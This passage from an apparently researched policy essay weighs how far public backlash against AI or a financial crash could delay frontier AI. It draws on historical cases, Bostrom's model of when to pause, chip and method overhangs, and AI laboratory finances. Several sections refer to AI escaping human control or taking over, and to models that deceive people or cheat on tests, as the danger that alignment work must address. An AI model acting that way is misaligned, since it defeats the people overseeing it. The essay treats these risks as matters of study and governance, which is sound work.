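The delay was long. Utilities ordered no further reactors that they later finished until 2008, when a Georgia utility signed a contract for two at its Vogtle site. These joined the grid in 2023 and 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Altogether, companies cancelled plans for 172 GW of nuclear capacity, more than the combined capacity of all operating, retired and prospective US reactors (Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and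 future capacity* (2023)).

However, many of the reactors already under construction were completed in the 1980s, and the US had commissioned more than 100 by 1990. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee did not start up until 2016, 43 years after construction began (Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*). Many data centers already under construction may likewise be completed despite opposition.

Opposition to nuclear power also increased the risk from air pollution. Without new reactors, utilities burned more coal and gas, and pollution from coal kills people even when plants operate normally. AI Impacts says that blocking reactors has sometimes caused thousands of deaths a year in the countries that did it. The opposition also slowed engineers in learning to build reactors safely, which left the US relying on designs from the 1960s and 1970s.

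### Genetically modified crops and supersonic airliners

American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996, and such crops now make up more than 90% of the country's maize, soybeans and cotton. Many Europeans feared that the crops would be unsafe to eat, spread their genes to wild plants or give a few companies control over farming. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. Its farmers still grow almost none, apart from one insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

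European opposition to genetically modified crops mainly changed where people grew and developed them. Europe still imports large amounts of modified soybeans for animal feed. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. If voters in one region restricted AI but still bought AI services from abroad, the effect on global AI progress could be similarly small.

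Opponents of supersonic airliners worried about sonic booms, airport noise and damage to the ozone layer. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the US banned civil supersonic flight over land. The ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it. Concorde, a British and French airliner, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mostly across the Atlantic.

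Congress ended Boeing's supersonic airliner project even though Britain, France and the Soviet Union were building competing aircraft, which shows that a country can drop out of a technological race. But the United States lost little by dropping out, since Concorde used so much fuel that only the British and French national airlines bought it. A government would find it much harder to give up a lead in AI.

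### Human cloning and research taboos

Opponents of human reproductive cloning stopped it before anyone had used it. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many countries banned the creation of cloned babies. People feared that the children would be unhealthy, or that parents would treat them as products. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. Scientists have continued to clone animals, and some have made cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells.

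Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though they have no explicit agreement to abstain and might gain a competitive advantage. One scientist in China edited babies' genes anyway and went to prison. A norm against gene editing can still prevent most of the harm if one scientist breaks it, but a single laboratory breaking a norm against dangerous AI might cause a catastrophe.

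Cloning is also easier to give up than AI. Dolly was the only success from 277 eggs, so trying the method on people would mean many failed pregnancies, and few customers would want the result.

Opponents have also limited research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. AI Impacts says climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented this research, although the benefits could reach trillions of dollars a year. This makes Miller's idea that stigma could slow AI more plausible. But stigma can also fade quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on the subject, the number of papers about it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

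Some opponents of geoengineering experiments objected that nobody had shown geoengineering was safe, but researchers lacked that evidence partly because people had opposed the experiments. A backlash against AI could similarly deprive alignment researchers of evidence if it stopped them from studying dangerous behaviour in capable models. Grace gives the medical example of strep A vaccines. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterial infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

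Scientists have also paused research briefly and then resumed it more carefully. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, they resumed most of the work under safety guidelines but still prohibited some experiments. The pause resembles the slowdown Amodei proposes, but the scientists started it themselves, without pressure from a public revolt.

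### The cases compared

The table gives the main result of each case. Other causes, especially cost, contributed to several of the delays.

| Technology | What people feared | What stopped | How long | Where the activity moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jennies in Somerset | Lost work | Use | About ten years | Lancashire, where workers soon accepted them |
| Gig mills and shearing frames in Wiltshire | Lost skilled work | Use | Several years | A few determined mill owners |
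| Gig mills and shearing frames in Yorkshire | Lost skilled work | Nothing for long | No lasting delay | It stayed |
| Threshing machines | Lost winter income | Use | About ten years in many districts | Back to hand threshing |
| US nuclear power | Accidents, radiation and waste | New production | More than 30 years | Coal, gas and reactors abroad |
| Modified crops in the EU | Unsafe food, harm to nature, corporate control | Approval, then most growing | Six years for approvals; more than 25 for most growing | The Americas |
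| Supersonic airliners in the US | Noise and ozone damage | Production and use over land | More than 50 years over land | Europe and ocean routes |
| Human reproductive cloning | Unhealthy children, children as products | Research and use | Nearly 30 years so far | Animals and stem cells |
| Geoengineering | Unknown side effects | Most research, especially experiments | Decades | Academic papers |

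Opponents limited use or production more often than research.

### How far AI resembles these technologies

Frontier AI is in some ways easier to stop than threshing machines were, because only a few companies can train a frontier model and they need enormous data centers. Threshers were spread among hundreds of farmers. AI Impacts expects the lessons from nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that governments can easily track. The governor of Texas held up many planned data centers with one order.

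The comparison with nuclear power is weaker in other respects. An inspector can recognise a half-built reactor, but may not be able to tell whether a data center is training an AI or updating a search engine. Trained models are also harder to restrict than reactors, because people can copy them onto a hard drive and, as Barnett notes, run them on a small cluster.

AI also makes money faster than nuclear power. A reader who replied to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argued that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later. A reactor often takes more than ten years to build, so politicians who restrict reactors give up benefits that nobody has seen yet, whereas restricting AI would take away something that voters and employers already use.

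Profit may explain much of why some delays lasted longer than others. Mill owners and farmers could quickly profit from their machines, and opposition delayed the machines by about ten years at most. Nuclear plants and supersonic airliners had serious financial problems apart from any opposition. AI Impacts says its cases may not show strong resistance to temptation, mainly because it is unclear who could have captured the benefits. Genetically modified crops are an exception, because they made money and most European farmers still don't grow them, though Europe could import them.

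Limits on use may slow AI development less than they slowed nuclear power. Engineers mainly learn to build better reactors by building reactors, so stopping construction slowed development too. AI Impacts is very uncertain whether limiting the use of dangerous AI would slow its development in the same way, because developers may be able to improve it with little public use. Laboratories use their own models internally, which suggests that AI development depends only weakly on public use.

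National rivalry makes AI harder to stop than most of the technologies in the table. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival countries that would both gain from restraint. An agreement between them would hold only if each could respond in time when the other secretly advanced. The paper examines a proposal in which the US and China agree in 2029 not to race, then pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. A spontaneous public revolt in one country would not come with such an agreement.

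Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison on this point. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a short period after the Second World War when the great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race, and some influential people considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly. The effort to avoid an arms race failed. For more than 30 years, no civilian reactor was ordered in the US that was later completed, but the country kept its nuclear weapons throughout. A backlash against AI could similarly restrict commercial products while governments protected military projects.

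On the other hand, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that innovation depends on many conditions, including educated people, available capital and the rule of law, and that countries which ignore international norms rarely attract it. Copying a technology that already exists is much easier. If this applies to AI, restrictions in the leading country would slow its rivals too, because they would have fewer advances to copy. The effect would be smaller for China, which already has strong AI laboratories.

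Backlash may also have to succeed more completely against AI than against nuclear power. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so stopping half of them removes about half the danger. If a single AI system could threaten the whole world, stopping most laboratories would not be enough. Partial success could still give alignment researchers more time, but only if it slowed the laboratories closest to building such a system.

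### Why remembered cases are a poor sample

We cannot estimate how often opposition works by counting the successes in the table, because people remember and study unusual cases. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists technologies that somebody had a strong reason to pursue but did not. Maas, an AI governance researcher, has listed about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. These collections show that restraint happens, but they leave out technologies that spread despite resistance, so we can't use them to estimate opposition's success rate either.

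Failed opposition is also easy to forget. Griffin notes that historians rarely find records of people complaining about a new machine or threatening to break it. Most of these complaints probably had no effect, so a complete list would contain many more failures. Some successes are missing too, because if researchers quietly dropped an idea for fear of a public outcry, later generations may assume it would never have worked.

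A study of one technology in many places avoids part of this problem, because it includes the places where nothing happened. In Caprettini and Voth's data, about three-quarters of the parishes with threshing machines had no riot, even during the largest wave of unrest in English history. This is a rare estimate of how often a machine that displaces workers provokes a riot. But it doesn't measure how often riots slow the machine's adoption, and it covers farm workers who couldn't vote, while workers who lose their jobs to AI have more ways to respond.

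### What range of delays is plausible

The cases support delays of anywhere from zero to about fifty years, which is too wide a range to be much use as a forecast. Focusing on the cases most like frontier AI can narrow it a little.

Judging by the English machines, backlash might delay a profitable technology that people already use by zero to ten years, and only in certain places. There is less evidence about research, and it is more mixed. Biologists paused some DNA experiments for about a year, while taboos have held back human cloning and geoengineering for decades. Those taboos formed before either field had a large industry to defend it, whereas AI already has one.

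A reasonable first guess is that a public backlash without binding limits on development would delay frontier AI by a few years at most. Delays of decades would probably require laws or strong norms covering research as well as products, in every country able to build frontier models.

This guess has weak support. It relies on a handful of well-known cases, several of which had important causes other than public opposition. None of the technologies involved was as profitable, as easy to copy and as important to national rivalry as AI, and none could speed up its own development.

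## What a delay is worth to alignment research

A one-month delay in frontier AI may give researchers less than a month of useful alignment work. They may not yet have models worth studying. The backlash that caused the delay may also deprive them of funding, colleagues or computing power. And some delays shrink once a restriction ends, because laboratories catch up.

### Delay before the window and inside it

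Suppose AI would normally take two years to go from greatly speeding up alignment research to being able to escape human control. If a moratorium stops AI development for a year before this period begins, the period starts a year later but still lasts two years. A one-year stop during the period extends it to three years.

Time before the window still has some value, because researchers can use it to work on theory, train newcomers and improve computer security. But they do this work at human speed. If AI inside the window let them work five times as fast, they would get as much done in one year there as in five years before it.

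A pause in 2027 would give researchers more time for AI-run experiments but would mostly postpone AI's help with conceptual work. Carlsmith adds that AI might be able to help countries coordinate before it can do much for alignment research, so a pause that comes too early to help alignment research could still help negotiation.

### When to spend limited restraint

Carlsmith argues that if companies and governments will tolerate only limited restraint, it makes sense to use it inside the window, when the time gained can go to radical improvements that AI makes possible. Restraint after the window closes would mean working with systems that could already disempower humanity.

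He then questions whether the supply of restraint is limited. Early efforts might make later ones easier by giving people practice at forming coalitions, starting to build the necessary infrastructure and making strong policies seem realistic. He also thinks people are right to distrust anyone who races towards disaster while promising to brake at the last second, because racing creates momentum. He concludes that there is no decisive argument for saving restraint for the window.

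The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, fears that people might decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Neither he nor Carlsmith offers data on this. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 and was proposing industry-wide limits two months later. This slightly favours Carlsmith's view, but one company's behaviour is weak evidence of how voters would react.

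People also disagree about how close the critical period is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) spoke with Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, who thinks it is too early to pause, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who wants a substantial slowdown. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. A pause in 2027 could come years too early if Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is right, but waiting even a year could be too late if Kokotajlo is right.

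This uncertainty strengthens the case for early preparations such as tracking chips, even if the actual halt should come later.

### How quickly the value of waiting runs out

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once developers have AGI (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) and then to slow down. The table lists his phases.

| Period | Safety progress | Reason |
|---|---|---|
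| Before AGI | Moderate | Researchers can study only weaker systems |
| First weeks or months of AGI | Very fast | They can test the real system and use it in their work |
| About the next year | Fast | They have already solved the easiest problems |
| Several more years | Moderate | Fewer tractable problems remain |
| After that | Very slow | What remains is fundamental research |

He assumed these rates rather than measuring them, but his reasoning is plausible. With these rates, the best strategy in his models is often to develop AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before companies deploy it widely.

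A simpler model, with a constant rate of safety progress, shows why the speed of research during a delay matters so much. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before superintelligence and at a lower rate m₁ after a successful launch, because AI improves medicine. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research continues. Waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die of other causes in the meantime. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

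t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, the inverses of the remaining life expectancies he assumes. The formula then gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
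| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In this model, very slow safety research makes too little progress during a delay to justify the deaths in the meantime, while very fast research finishes soon and needs little delay. If a backlash cut safety progress from 20% a year to 1%, there would be no case for waiting in the model.

The exact waits depend heavily on Bostrom's decision to count only the interests of people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept much longer delays to reduce the risk of extinction.

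His pause may also come too late for Carlsmith's purposes. The system researchers would learn the most from might already be able to escape, in which case safety research would progress fastest after the window had closed.

### Chips and methods that improve during a pause

Suppose a law bans training any model larger than today's for a year, while factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better training methods. When the ban ends, a laboratory can use the year's new chips and methods to train its next model. It might soon reach the level it would have reached without the ban. The ban would then hardly delay the date when AI could escape human control, and alignment researchers would have missed the chance to test their methods in small steps on intermediate models.

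Bostrom lists this overhang objection among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that society would lose the chance to adapt to weaker AI first. In his extreme case, a pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware.

The size of an overhang depends on what the restriction covers. A ban on training leaves every chip available for use when the ban ends. Blocking a data center creates less overhang, unless the chips meant for it are stockpiled. In either case, catching up would still take a laboratory months, because it would have to train and test a large model.

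In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace argues that people worried about AI often treat any nonzero force as unlimited, so they count a delay that can't last forever as no delay. That habit makes objections like this one seem decisive, but an overhang might cancel half of a two-year pause and still leave a year. She also points out that Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. So people can be slow to exploit a valuable discovery, though AI laboratories are much more eager than the drug makers of the 1930s were.

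Limits on chips have the opposite weakness, because methods can keep improving without new chips. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each grew fourfold a year, freezing computing power would make a year's progress take two years. If methods instead improved 60-fold a year, the highest estimate that Peter Barnett cites, a year's progress would take about 16 months under a freeze. Both figures assume that better methods don't depend on more chips. If they do, a freeze would cause a longer delay.

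Some proposals therefore target algorithmic progress. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues in an interview (Patel, 2026) that laboratories should pause such progress until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, and American laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

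### Less careful developers catching up

One objection Grace listed in 2022 was that campaigns against AI slow the most careful companies and the most open countries, so reckless developers reach dangerous AI first. She replied that an AI likely to destroy the world is useless to whoever builds it, so there is no deep economic pressure to make one. Her argument holds only if the rival developers believe the danger is real.

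Kokotajlo gives a more practical reply in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox. He says the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. But this argument supports short delays better than long ones, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy once they caught up.

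Much therefore depends on how long a delay alignment needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

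A single company could also make its pause conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a company that stops frontier training, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to stop. He admits that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do.

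A popular backlash is much harder to make conditional on what foreign laboratories do. Voters who ban data centers because of their own electricity bills have no reason to lift the ban when a foreign laboratory pulls ahead.

### Whether alignment research needs the newest models

Grace also recorded the view that safety work is best done just before dangerous AI arrives, so developers should get as close as possible and then stop. Amodei's argument that a pause made little sense in 2023 is a milder version of this view. Even if it is right, researchers may not need a new model every few months. They have barely begun to study the current ones, and could spend a long time finding out why those models deceive people or cheat on tests.

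Researchers can learn only so much from current models. Christiano expects that better grading and fixes for models that cheat to earn rewards will help for the next few generations, but he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI finds the solution. That may take more capable AI than exists today, and a complete halt would postpone that help.

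This favours slow progress over a long stop. Kokotajlo wants AI to keep improving every year, at an ordinary pace, without an intelligence explosion. Researchers would then have new models to study and enough time to study them.

Alignment could gain resources during such a slowdown. Larsen and Dean illustrate their plan with a laboratory that cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%. The share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. But the laboratory could return the chips to capabilities research as soon as the limit ended. Larsen and Dean say the year they expect to gain would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

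### How a backlash could slow alignment more than capabilities

An extra year is worthless if alignment work slows too much during it. If the window grows from two years to three, researchers do less in total if their pace falls by more than a third. If it grows by only three months, a fall of more than a ninth is enough. A badly aimed backlash could do this in several ways:

- Lost compute. Laboratories short of chips may cut alignment experiments first, and researchers at universities and charities may be unable to pay the higher price of renting chips.
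- Stigma. Besides facing public anger at AI researchers in general, alignment researchers may look to the industry like allies of its opponents. Bostrom warns that a push for a pause could lead companies to close ranks, play down the risks and cut the influence and funding of safety researchers.
- Bans that cover safety research. A broad law could forbid the deceptive models that researchers build for study, and Sterri and Skjelbred feared that a labour movement might stop alignment research altogether. An inspector can also recognise an openly published deception experiment much more easily than a secret improvement in training.
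- Loss of public access. If companies stop selling their best models, outside alignment researchers lose access to them, while the companies' own capabilities researchers do not.

Badly designed rules can do similar damage without banning anything. Bostrom describes "safety theater", in which filling in forms crowds out work that would reduce the risk. He also worries that a pause that exempts national security would move AI into military programmes that are less transparent and perhaps less competent at alignment.

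These harms are avoidable. A law can exempt approved safety research, and a government can pay for compute that only alignment researchers may use. But somebody has to ask for such measures, and people angry about jobs or electricity bills have little reason to.

### Bostrom's warning and the answers to it

Bostrom thinks a moratorium that officials design for practical reasons is less likely to last too long than one that comes from a "general political anti-AI mobilization" and stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. Agitation for a pause could also radicalise some people, even to violence, and polarise opinion until institutions can no longer pass careful safety policies. If nobody heeded the warnings about AI and no catastrophe followed, the people who gave them would lose credibility.

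He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, so his list can't show that a backlash would do more harm than good. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more funding for safety research as a compromise if a campaign for a pause fails.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, disputes several of the same worries. She thinks the stakes of overregulating AI are tiny compared with those of underregulating it, and expects that badly designed rules would mostly slow AI unintentionally. She also thinks that involving the public is not very dangerous, and that people are unlikely to leave AI switched off for an extremely long time. She compares the fear of never restarting to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

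Her argument about stakes is persuasive against the fear of slowing AI too much. It is less persuasive against the concern that rules could reduce alignment work without delaying the danger, as a law would if it cut off outside safety researchers while laboratories continued their internal work.

The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) disagrees about restarting in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that short-term progress in AI depends on investment, which depends on momentum. A pause would frighten investors and probably begin an "AI winter", leaving only gradual improvements in chips to drive progress. Bostrom adds that the people in charge might always prefer to wait a little longer, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

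A pause that never ended would be a great loss if superintelligence could cure most diseases, but it wouldn't shorten the time for alignment work. The worry that a pause would become permanent is also hard to combine with the overhang objection, which is that AI capabilities would jump suddenly when the pause ended. If investors flee and nobody can restart the industry, there won't be a jump. People who oppose a pause on both grounds need to say when they expect each outcome.

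Other critics reject Bostrom's general approach. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter expected people to quote its surgery metaphor and nautical slogan as support for going faster in general, even though the calculation leaves out most moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a complicated ethical question and didn't endorse that part as the whole answer.

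### Features of a useful delay

A delay is most likely to help alignment research under these conditions:

- It comes when AI can already speed up much of the research but can't yet escape. If Bostrom's phases are roughly right, the first months after researchers get a much more useful system are worth more than the same number of months later.
- It slows both chips and methods, and lets models improve in small steps. A ban on large training runs alone invites a sudden jump when it ends.
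- Alignment researchers, including those outside the big companies, keep their funding, their compute, legal permission for risky experiments and access to the newest models.
- The closest rivals slow down too, or the restriction ends if they refuse. Laboratories use the time to secure their models against theft.
- It ends because of evidence about safety, rather than on a fixed date. Bostrom modelled a developer who doesn't know whether a new system's risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and who tests it each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. The tests are crude and can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the expected result, because the developer can launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. This works only if the people in charge are willing to let a failed test stop them.

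## What a financial crash would do to AI laboratories

A financial crash could delay frontier AI because laboratories order compute years ahead, relying on investors, lenders and future revenue to pay for it. Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons AI's growth might depart from its trend before 2030. But nobody would choose when a crash came, and it could reduce alignment work as well as capabilities research.

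### How exposed the industry was in late 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5%, which left it nearly 12% below its October record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Investors were already worried about financing and returns, and now feared that the victorious Democrats would delay data centers. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that CoreWeave and Nebius, smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips, had lost at least half their market value in a month. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

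The shares partly recovered, then fell again. On 4 December the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly 8% after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets and Semafor reported that Nvidia might delay a financial filing, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026).

Debt makes these falls more dangerous. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 amount. These companies' debts and off-balance-sheet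 commitments total more than $4 trillion.

A financial crash would affect the two leading laboratories differently. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it needs new funding to keep operating as it does now. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the same quarter and lost $567 million, so its revenue nearly covered its costs.

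Anthropic's weakness in a crash is the computing it has promised to buy. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts its commitments at $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Anthropic must pay much of this even if its customers use little, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts $131 billion in hand before the company's initial public offering in November, which raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Together, these sums would cover a little over a quarter of the $750 billion.

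The sale also shows that falling share prices don't necessarily cut off a laboratory's funding. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). To matter for alignment, a crash would have to be deep enough that investors and lenders refuse most new funding for AI for a year or more.

### How circular financing makes a crash worse

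In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money that the customer uses to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory that earns $5 billion from its own customers. The laboratory spends all $15 billion on cloud computing, and the cloud company spends $12 billion of that on the chip maker's chips. The table shows what happens if the chip maker doesn't invest again the next year.

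| Payment | With the investment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers to laboratory | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Chip maker to laboratory | $10 billion | None |
| Laboratory to cloud company | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| Cloud company to chip maker | $12 billion | $4 billion |

Chip sales fall by two-thirds even though the laboratory hasn't lost any customers. The chip maker's shares in the laboratory probably lose value too, which leaves the chip maker less able to invest. In the good year, the three companies report a combined $32 billion of sales, but only $5 billion comes from outside the group.

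Real arrangements are more complicated, but some are similar. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic and sell it compute.

The chips in these deals are real and do useful work, and suppliers may have good reasons to invest in a growing customer. The danger is that investors treat the chip maker's sales as independent evidence of demand. Telecom equipment makers had the same problem before 2001. Lucent promised to lend its customers about $8 billion and lost heavily when many of them failed.

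### What a laboratory would cut

New funding would stop first. A laboratory that had planned to sell shares would have to accept a much lower price or wait, and its lenders would charge higher interest. Revenue could fall as well, since many of its customers are start-ups that depend on the same investors.

The laboratory would then try to get out of its orders for chips and data centers. Some contracts make this easy. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute under a deal that runs to May 2029, but either company can end it on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX could also end the deal and keep the chips for itself. It trains its Grok models in the same data centers, according to its filing, quoted in Willison (2026).

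A nearly finished training run would probably continue, because the laboratory would already have paid for most of it and would need a new model to sell. Later runs would shrink. The best reason to expect a crash to slow capabilities is that research takes most of the compute, and a company in trouble will protect whatever brings in revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If it had to cut the total by 40% without turning customers away, its research budget would fall by half.

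Laying off researchers would save less money than cutting compute, but some researchers would leave anyway, because laboratories pay them partly in shares, which would lose much of their value. Google or Meta, which make large profits from advertising, could hire them.

After a crash, a laboratory that couldn't pay its bills would probably become part of a larger company. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but the next year Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff and paid it about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Mergers would leave fewer laboratories, which might make it easier for them to agree on limits. But a buyer doesn't have to keep the safety promises of the company it buys.

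Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that American AI companies could turn to military contracts to survive a crash, because government spending is more reliable. It also predicts that China would withstand a crash better, partly because its technology companies have more diverse sources of funding. A crash could therefore slow American laboratories while their Chinese rivals caught up, and move some of the remaining work into secret programmes.

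### Chips that exist and chips on order

Existing chips would stay in use through all but the most extreme crash, because they would still earn more than they cost to run. Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run, with the rest going to repay the loans used to buy it. If the rent fell to $1, the owner might go bankrupt, but whoever took over the chip would still make money by running it.

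Planned compute is much more fragile, because a data center that exists only as a permit and a letter of intent may never open. After the midterms, UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US capacity expected to open in 2028. A shortage of money would threaten many of the same projects.

A crash wouldn't necessarily make existing chips cheaper to rent. Rents would fall if the crash happened because customers didn't want AI, but they could rise if only the financing had failed, because demand would keep growing while no new chips arrived. Demand for AI was still growing fast in late 2026, so cheap compute is less certain than people who remember the dot-com crash might expect.

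### How soon frontier models would slow

Suppose investors stopped funding AI laboratories in January 2027. Chips ordered under binding contracts might keep arriving for another six to nine months, so laboratories could train that year's models roughly as planned. The first training runs with much less compute than planned would start in late 2027, and the resulting models would come out in the first half of 2028, after several months of training and testing.

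The delay depends on how much growth slows. Epoch AI expects the total capacity of leading AI chips to grow about 2.3-fold a year. If a crash halved that pace, to about 1.5-fold a year, capacity after two years would be 2.3 times its starting level instead of 5.3 times, a year behind schedule. If compute and better methods contribute equally to progress, and methods keep improving at the same rate, models would be about six months behind.

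These figures are guesses about an industry that has never had a crash at this scale. A laboratory that couldn't pay its rent would slow down within months, though its chips would probably go to a competitor. As with a freeze on chips, the delay would be longer if better methods depend on more compute.

The lag matters because laboratories might train dangerous models soon. If Amodei is right about AI swarms, a crash at the start of 2027 would do little to stop these models, because laboratories would already have trained them or be about to.

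### The railway mania and the dot-com crash

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Many middle-class families lost their savings. But construction spending kept rising until 1847, partly because investors had bought shares in instalments and companies could make them pay the rest. Railway companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament had authorised, but the network still grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850. The next railway-building boom didn't come until the 1860s.

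In the dot-com crash, the Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and it took until 2015 to regain its peak. Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to lay far more optical fibre than anyone needed. One of them, Global Crossing, spent more than $10 billion on a worldwide network and went bankrupt in 2002. A Singaporean company then bought a majority stake for $250 million. US business spending on computers, communications equipment and software took about five years to return to its 2000 level.

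| | Railway mania | Dot-com crash |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in shares | About two-thirds over five years | 78% over two and a half years |
| What investors lost | Savings, and lines that were never built | Thousands of start-ups, and telecom companies' debts |
| What remained | A network three times as large | Cheap fibre, data centers and trained engineers |
| Next investment boom or recovery | More than ten years | About five years |

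In both cases, use of the technology kept growing. Amazon survived losing more than 90% of its market value after the dot-com crash, and later companies such as YouTube depended on the cheap fibre. If AI follows this pattern, a crash would slow construction for years, but AI would keep spreading through the economy.

After a crash, AI chips would stay useful for less time than fibre-optic cable or railway track, which can last for decades. Newer chips do much more work for the same electricity, so a chip bought in 2026 may not be worth running by the early 2030s. The data-centre buildings and grid connections would last longer and could let laboratories expand quickly once investors returned. This capacity for rapid expansion would be an overhang like the one a moratorium might leave.

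The railway case also suggests that share prices are a poor guide to a slowdown, since construction peaked two years after shares did. Chip deliveries would be a better sign, although they would lag too, because customers order chips months in advance.

### Whether safety teams go first

Companies have often cut work on the risks of AI while protecting the work that builds it:

- Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven. Microsoft was investing billions in OpenAI at the same time, although it kept a separate office that sets its rules for responsible AI.
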